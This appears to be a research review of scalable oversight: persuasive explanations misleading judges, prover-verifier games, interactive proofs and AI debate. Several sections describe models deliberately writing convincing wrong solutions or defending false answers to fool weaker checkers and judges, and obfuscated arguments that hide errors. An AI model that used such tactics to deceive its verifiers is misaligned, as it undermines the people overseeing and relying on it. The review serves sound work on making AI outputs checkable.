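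Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called definitely incorrect when those answers came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when they came with empty text. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more right answers.

Two judges did not follow the pattern. The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose threshold rose by the same small amount with real explanations as with empty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also improved with empty explanations, so the arguments can't explain all of its gain. On a separate set of images, Luna did become more likely to accept wrong answers.

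The judges answered only 52% of the questions correctly on average, and they ran at the lowest reasoning setting. To test whether judges are harder to persuade when they can answer the question themselves, Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions, which the judges got right 93% of the time, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive arguments still lowered the rejection rate for these answers from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about six points.

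Warnings helped somewhat. Telling judges to accept answers conservatively made them reject a quarter more wrong answers than they did with explanations alone, and telling them to work out an answer first made them reject 13% more, though the benefit varied widely between judges. Zhou's arithmetic judge gained far more from committing to its own answer first, but it could solve nearly all of the problems.

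### People reading AI explanations

Researchers noticed a similar effect in people before chatbots were in wide use. In a 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations whether or not the system was right (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT's explanations on 308 US adults, using 12 factual questions such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw right and wrong answers, with or without an explanation and with or without three source links, and then gave their own answer.

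| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed more with the wrong answers than the right ones from the start. Explanations raised agreement with both. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with the right answers and lowering it with the wrong ones, even though people clicked on a link only about 28% of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

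Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high school graduates. The participants judged answers to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and were paid extra for each correct verdict. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of text.

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people accept more answers regardless of correctness. In the detailed results, however, acceptance rose mainly for right answers. After-the-fact explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong answers only from 54.2% to 58.0%. The model's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers to 75.0% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54.0%, so these readers were a little better at telling right answers from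 wrong ones. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, and a shift of four points could easily be chance.

The participants also rated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the after-the-fact explanations helpful 83% of the time and the model's actual reasoning 56.5% of the time. A different model wrote the after-the-fact explanations, without access to the process they seemed to describe.

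Yes-or-no verdicts don't record how sure a reader is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and then estimate the probability that its answer was right. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' own internal probabilities, which the readers never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the gap shows that readers were not getting useful information about likely errors.

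Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of how sure the model was. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence did help. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which an explanation's wording, such as "I am not sure", happened to fit the model's probability. People then distinguished right answers from wrong ones more successfully. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, since someone can know that an answer is probably wrong without knowing which of the others is right.

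### When the reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that results in this field are so mixed because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. Some arithmetic problems are clear exceptions. A reader told that 8,051 is not a prime number has to trust the claim or do a lot of dividing, unless the explanation adds that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, which takes one multiplication to check. This explanation helps because it makes the answer easy to check, whether or not it describes how anyone found the factors.

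Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found sharply different results for two kinds of puzzle. In the first, people had to find the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes. The 27 participants got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

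The second kind was logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time. Each group had 20 people.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
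| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

With the AI's explanations, people followed more of its right answers and also corrected more of its errors, so they ended up more accurate than the AI alone. This matches justification B in the 100-answer example and shows that explanations do not always work by lowering the reader's threshold. Under Fok's theory, the likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. A verbal description of shapes is harder to match to a grid, and checking it may take as much work as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues did not test this reason directly. Even the best group left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

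Kim and colleagues found another easy check by accident. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People relied less on wrong answers with such explanations than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. So an explanation can expose an error if it contains signs of the error that an ordinary reader can find. Training that makes explanations more consistent without making the answers more accurate would remove those signs, and Wen and colleagues saw something like this in their trained model's arguments.

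### A score for justifications that expose errors

Zhu and colleagues developed their balanced score to find out whether better models write justifications that are easier to check. Its four cells are the wrong answers that raters accept when they see only the answer, the wrong answers they reject, the right answers they reject and the right answers they accept. The raters then judge again with the justification, and the score is the average of the four shares of correct verdicts:

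v = ¼(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

The equal weights give a justification as much credit for rescuing a reader from a mistake as for leaving a correct verdict undisturbed.

Three AI raters gave the verdicts. The table follows one model, Tulu 3.1-8B, through its training on grade-school math problems. The preference stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The last four columns give the share of correct verdicts in each cell after the raters saw the justification.

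| Stage of training | Model's accuracy | Score | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected | Right, first rejected | Right, first accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 32.4% | 0.737 | 70.3% | 89.7% | 63.3% | 71.6% |
| After training on examples | 65.9% | 0.854 | 71.7% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 95.5% |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 60.2% | 82.4% | 88.9% | 97.7% |
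| Final model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 65.6% | 83.0% | 89.7% | 97.4% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose greatly through training while verifiability stagnated. This conclusion fits the later stages better than the whole process. From the first stage to the last, the verifiability score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 in all eight combinations of two models and four sets of questions, and most of each gain came from training on examples. After that stage, Tulu's accuracy on the questions in the table rose by another 22 points while its verifiability score fell slightly. On the other three sets, both models' verifiability scores rose a little after that stage.

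Preference training had a more uniform effect, lowering 14 of the 16 scores for wrong answers and raising 14 of the 16 for right answers. Raters therefore accepted more answers of both kinds, much as Cai and colleagues' judges did when they saw an explanation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every response more fluent and so removes cues that would have revealed errors.

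This comparison did not hold the answers fixed, so there is another possible explanation. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong tend to be harder, and errors on hard questions are harder to spot no matter how the model explains them.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. The most accurate models usually had the lowest scores. Raters who had rejected a wrong answer to a grade-school problem kept that verdict only 26% of the time when they saw DeepSeek-V3's justification. But DeepSeek-V3 got just 4% of these problems wrong, so the figure is based on very few errors. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception. It was 90% accurate on competition mathematics and had the best score of the seven models tested there.

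The raters' instructions may also have exaggerated the harm. Raters could reason briefly when they saw only the answer, but had to give an immediate verdict when they saw the justification. Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it best matched the verdicts of 19 students who judged answers to 40 competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. That difference is about four judgments out of more than 140, which is too small to show that the justifications did harm. But the justifications gave these students little help.

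When the AI raters had to give an immediate verdict, adding a justification to the answer raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. They did just as well, at 85.0%, when they saw only the answer but could reason about it first. A justification can apparently substitute for reasoning the reader has not done, and it helps less when the reader has already done that reasoning.

### Adding information from outside the justification

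Zhu and colleagues also rewrote justifications while keeping the answers fixed, which avoids the problem of changing questions. Changing the style did not reliably help. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler wording each lowered the score on grade-school mathematics for all three models tested. Adding expressions of doubt to the least confident responses also did little, and adding them to every response usually worked about as well.

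That last result seems to conflict with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that well-matched expressions of doubt help people. One difference is that Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, while Zhu and colleagues used random samples. Confidence in those samples may have been a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

Two methods did help, and both add information that the original justification lacked. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares a response with several other attempts at the same question and notes where they differ. It then rewrites the justification to show which steps are doubtful. If the original treats 90 minutes as 1.9 hours and the other attempts use 1.5, the new version can flag the conversion. Reflect-and-rephrase raised the score for all three models on both sets of mathematics problems, by 0.024 to 0.083. For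 Tulu on grade-school problems, raters caught 61% of the wrong answers they had first accepted, up from 42%.

The method did not work reliably on factual questions, and for two of the three models it worsened results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that comparing attempts can catch a wrong calculation, but a false claim has to be checked against the facts. A model that has learned a false claim may repeat it in every attempt.

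The method used for factual questions was oracle-rephrase. One model lists the claims in a justification, and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marks each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The first model then adds a visible note after every doubtful claim. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086 for all three models on both sets of factual questions tested.

Oracle-rephrase is more useful as evidence of what readers lack than as a practical remedy, because a model that can check every claim could often answer the question itself. Both methods also work only on finished text. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to train models to write justifications that expose their own errors.

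## Training solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Training a model to win a judge's approval also rewards it for wrong answers that the judge accepts. Prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, train the judge too. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to judge them, using wrong solutions that a model wrote to fool it. The hope is that solutions a weak verifier can check will also be easier for people to check.

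### Completeness and soundness

The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two networks of dots and lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the dots would turn one network into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the claim is true, but any prover can only guess if it is false. A false claim therefore has about a 1 in 8 million chance of surviving 23 rounds, however powerful the prover is.

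In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted two properties of such proofs to language models. Let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts solution z to problem x, and 0 otherwise.

Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also require the helpful prover to solve every problem x, so its solution h(x) must always be correct and the verifier must accept it, giving v(x, h(x)) = 1.

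Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution z that any model of the same kind as the prover might write, so v(x, z) must equal 0. Real models can only approximate either property.

A sound verifier rejects wrong answers even from a model that is searching for errors the verifier will accept. Ordinary approval training lacks soundness because it steers the model from mistakes the judge catches towards ones it misses, as happened with Zhou's arithmetic judge.

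### The game, round by round

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round of their game has two phases, and the developers repeat them several times:

1. The verifier learns from a mixture of right and wrong solutions, sorted by the answer key, to score right ones above wrong ones. In the first round, the wrong solutions are the prover's ordinary mistakes.
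2. The prover trains in two roles, which it receives as instructions. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The developers then add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again with fresh copies of both models. The new verifier trains on the solutions that fooled the last one, labeled as wrong, so the sneaky prover has to find a different trick.

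OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's answers to one problem changed between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age and reached 75. A reader has to go back to the question to catch that mistake.

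The reward that worked best depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average score for several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, which score 3 points above the average, 1 above, 1 below and 3 below. If the first is correct, its reward is 3. If the second is wrong, its reward is −1. The last two also get −1, even if they are correct, so a correct solution earns a positive reward only if the verifier scores it above the average.

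Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, giving the same low score to every solution with the wrong kind of answer for its role. It worked less well, apparently because the two roles settled into different styles, so a verifier could score solutions by recognising which role wrote them instead of learning to find errors. With the reward that worked better, a very small classifier could easily tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones early in training, but did little better than chance in the last round.

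Kirchner and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of the game, where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds, the two are complete and sound exactly when neither can gain by changing strategy. The proof assumes that the prover can write any solution, and it doesn't guarantee that training real models will reach this equilibrium.

### Results with human checkers

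For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover solely to reach correct answers. Its answers were still right, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. They then gave 75 contractors solutions from both kinds of training and from the starting model, with 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and made about 16,000 judgments.

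According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions optimised only for correctness as when judging less optimised ones. So training on an answer key can leave readers worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, even though it protects accuracy from a judge's mistakes. The 45-second time limit may explain some of the extra errors, since a long solution is hard to finish reading in that time. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped this training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

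Over the rounds of the game, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as they had judged the starting model's solutions.

The helpful prover's accuracy also improved only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

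The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a verifier ten times smaller than that, training became unstable and the solutions became nonsensical. With one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

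Retraining the verifier may not be enough by itself. In another version of the game, the prover was not assigned a role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier, which then learned from its mistakes. The verifier generally became harder to exploit, but people did not clearly get better at judging the solutions. The finding about people comes from a ten-person pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed, because participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired.

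The same pilot found that people became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors as the game went on. If that result holds up, a verifier can get better at rejecting wrong solutions while people become easier to fool, because only the verifier trains on the prover's new tricks. The helpful and sneaky provers are also a single model with different instructions, so the game produces a model that has practised both writing clearly and deceiving its checkers.

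More recent models show some of the same tension between accuracy and checkability. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They gave weaker models the first part of each chain and measured how often they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to produce chains that helped the weaker models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh out of 12 on this measure. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so a capable model's reasoning need not be hard to follow. The test used only chains that led to right answers, so it measures a weaker model's ability to build on sound work more directly than its ability to spot errors.

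### Separating the solver from the translator

In the original game, the prover has to use the same text to work out its answer and to explain it to the verifier. Rough notes, false starts and shortcuts may help a model find the answer but make the solution harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for the reader, and Kim and Lee built such a system.

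They first trained a solver only to get answers right, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which also sees the answer key, writes convincing solutions with wrong answers, and a verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Because the translator isn't responsible for solving the problem, completeness now means only that the verifier accepts the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct.

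The table gives accuracy on 1,024 new grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and convince | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but it concerns only the answer, and the translator's reasons may differ from the ones the solver used.

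The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the solver from the translator. The solver could reason at length before the translator wrote anything, whereas the single model had no separate chain of thought before its proof. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its low score. If so, letting one model think privately before writing its solution might recover much of the lost accuracy.

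The more serious limitation is that Kim and Lee did not test human readers. They observed that the translator's solutions became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Neither observation shows that people could find more errors. The verifier also had 1.5 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as the translator, which is a much smaller difference in size than the one that worked for Kirchner and colleagues.

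The translator writes its explanation after the solver's answer is fixed. The solver got 43% of test problems wrong, and keeping its answer on those meant justifying a mistake. In the idealised game, the translator earns more for making that justification convincing, and only a sound verifier can prevent this. In practice, Kim and Lee turned above-average verifier scores into penalties when the solver was wrong. But a below-average score always carried a 2-point penalty, which was larger than the penalty for even the highest possible score in a group of four attempts. The translator could therefore still do better by making a wrong answer somewhat convincing.

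A model that has the right idea may still fail to produce a proof that a sound verifier accepts. Shu and colleagues tested this with 100 tasks in which the verifier was a program with almost no chance of accepting a false claim. All the claims were true, so a perfect prover could have passed every task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. Of the 40 tasks that required several exchanges with the verifier, Sol failed eight despite finding the right method, for reasons such as mishandling the required format or running out of time.

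### Questions without known answers

Prover-verifier training needs an answer key in both phases. Without one, developers can't label the verifier's examples or tell whether a solution suits the prover's role. The trained verifier can evaluate solutions to new problems without a key, but its accuracy depends on how well its training carries over. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects with known answers would make solutions easier to check in subjects without known answers, but they could not test this because they trained on only one set of mathematics problems.

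Some work outside mathematics uses parts of the game. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), a helpful prover and an adversarial one choose which features a classifier sees, and the classifier can decline to answer when the features might mislead it. *RLAC* (2025) trains a model to write short biographies while a second model, the critic, picks one claim that is probably false. An outside program checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the writer does.

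On eight-sentence biographies, this training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The critic reduces the number of checks by picking out the claims most likely to be wrong, but those claims still have to be checked against Wikipedia.

A reader without an answer key still has some protection if each check has a known chance of exposing an error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what this requires when a person does the checking. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all of its 100 requirements. If the claim is false, at least one requirement fails, so checking one at random has at least a 1% chance of finding the problem. If the person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, a false claim has at most a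 99.1% chance of surviving one check. The claim would have to pass about 330 such checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. If each check had a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, about five would be enough.

This guarantee comes from the structure of the task, so it holds whatever the model outputs. No agreed list of requirements ensures that a false conclusion in a disputed moral argument breaks at least one of them, and Zhang and colleagues exclude statements that lack a definite truth value.

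Without such a structure, protection depends on the checker's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked them and could challenge its claims. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, or 9.1% when the researchers told Sonnet that its checker was smaller and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Neither model was trained for the task, so a prover trained to fool Haiku might succeed more often.

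Haiku did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many disciplines, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly. In runs that Zhang and colleagues took from Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, Haiku accepted 32.1% of wrong first answers without revision and only 25.0% of right ones. It probably didn't know enough to judge the claims. A stronger checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 73.5% of GPT-5.5's right first answers and 36.9% of its wrong ones.

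Human judgment can also replace the answer key. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops interactive proofs for tasks too long for a person to review in full. The checker needs human judgments on only a small part of the work. These proofs are an alternative to debate, in which a second model replies to the solution. Zhang and colleagues point out that protocols of this kind treat the human judgments as defining what is correct. The protocols can therefore show that a long answer follows from what people would say about its parts, but they don't protect against people being wrong about those parts.

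## Training and judging by debate

Prover-verifier training is meant to make the checker harder to fool. Debate leaves the judge unchanged and adds a second model that is rewarded for showing the judge what is wrong with the first model's answer. Both models are rewarded for persuading the judge, so debate helps only if persuading is easier for the side that is right.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two models and a human judge. Each model answers a question, the models then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only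 two weeks. A judge who stopped one statement earlier would have ruled out Bali without knowing about the faster service.

A debate can be short because it follows only the point in dispute. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle a very large class of problems by debate, including who should win a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

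With real models and people, debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues tested this on a toy problem. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from an AI judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. The honest program won 88.9% of debates when its opponent had to name a digit at the start, but 74.4% when the opponent could change its claim during the debate.

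### Arguments that nobody can refute

A false claim can survive a debate because the mistake behind it is too hard to find. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem, after seeing it in debates between people. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard claims, at least one of them false. The opponent may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. If one of 100 steps is false, an opponent who challenges a step at random has a 1% chance of picking it. Telling the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help, because a debater could say the same about a sound argument.

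In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than it takes to solve the task, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. A person has to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. For a long legal contract, that might mean reading a few sentences. But the method works only if the model can write its argument in steps that a careful person could check.

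*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the models leave most of the argument unwritten. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of the probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the argument contains a mistake that neither model can find, the estimator can give low probabilities throughout, and the prover can't show that any particular one is unreasonable.

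However, some true conclusions lose as well. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims all being true. If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. The proof's guarantee that an honest prover can win applies only if its argument doesn't depend on differences this small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their main theorem after finding an error in how they first defined this condition. They think people should be suspicious of arguments that fail it anyway, since human judgments of the individual claims are imprecise. Guan and Hou ran the first full trial of the method with trained language models. Their paper, *When Debate Fails*, reports misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

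Neither proof shows that people will judge the individual steps correctly. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believes a false statement might keep believing it whatever the other side argues.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In early experiments with people, Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried debates of one or two turns on QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues later used. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) report in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that these debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In their own debates, debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not see. These debates helped the judge when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

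*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first clear gains on these questions with language models as debaters. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story. One argued for the right answer to a question about it, and the other argued for the most tempting wrong answer. The judge never saw the story. The debate lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per argument, and a program marked which quotations really came from the story. For comparison, a single model, called a consultant, argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. The experimenters assigned it the wrong answer half the time.

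| What the judge had | AI judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The experimenters then made the models more persuasive without using an answer key. They had a model write several versions of each argument and kept the one rated most persuasive by another model, which, like the judge, had no access to the story. The AI judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

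The rules of the two games help explain the difference. A consultant that always succeeds leaves the judge right exactly half the time, because half of its assigned answers are wrong. In a debate, only one side can win, so extra skill changes the judge's accuracy only if it helps one side more than the other. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If a model has a rating of C when it argues for right answers and I when it argues for wrong ones, then in debates between two copies of it the judge's accuracy is

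1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400)).

By this formula, 76% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the side with the right answer. If the two ratings were equal, the judge would be right half the time, however persuasive the debaters were. In the experiment, the advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall.

Optimising models for persuasion can help a judge find the truth, but much of the effect probably depends on the judge being unable to read the story. A judge who knows nothing about the story learns something from every genuine quotation, and the debater with the right answer usually has better passages to quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story that supported it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage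 of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that some of the gain comes from the debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge getting better at checking arguments.

### Judges with prior beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on judges who had already given an opinion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about science and technology, one true and one false. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. People chose a statement, read the debate and then chose again. The study collected 507 human decisions in five conditions, only some of which had a single person judge a debate.

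In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant.

The rise with debate was significant, but the group was small, and the percentages fit a change from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 people. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of each group to hold the right general belief about the topic, so we would expect starting accuracy near 50%. Part of the rise could therefore be a return to chance after an unluckily low start, and with 92 people even 57.6% is compatible with guessing. Two other groups, which read a debate before discussing it, started closer to 50%. Their accuracy also rose after the debate, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither rise was significant on its own.

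AI judges started with much higher scores, probably because the facts were in their training data.

| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Debate therefore made some AI judges better and others worse, and the smallest model in the table fell to about the level of guessing.

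Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to start from a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before reading the debate and 8.1% afterward. Some other models improved after reading it, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 3.5% to 20.2%.

When panels of AI judges discussed a debate afterwards, the discussion did not always favour the correct answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 16.5% of the judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer, while only 8.6% of those who were wrong and outnumbered corrected theirs. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion did favour the correct answer. One possible reason is that copies of the same model make the same mistakes, although the mixed panels also differed in the personas assigned to the judges.

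### Training the debaters

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments without retraining the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves on QuALITY questions, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not raise accuracy. But the judge did almost as well after reading arguments from two consultants who defended opposite answers without replying to each other, so much of the benefit of debate may come from seeing both sides.

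In that study the experimenters assigned the answers, so training could teach a model to argue better but not to choose better answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested whether debate also makes the answers more accurate. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, served as both the generator, which solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic, which wrote a critique of the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the final answer was right. The experimenters never updated the judge, and they used the answer key only to measure the results.

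The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six verdicts favoured the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

As in other training on approval, the generator gains more from being right when the judge accepts many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose that without a critic, the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. A critic that exposes real mistakes might lower these rates to 76% and 10%, which widens the gap to 66 points. A critic that can discredit any answer might lower them to 20% and 10%, which narrows the gap to 10 points. The second critic still gets more reward, because it is rewarded for every rejection, including rejections of right answers.

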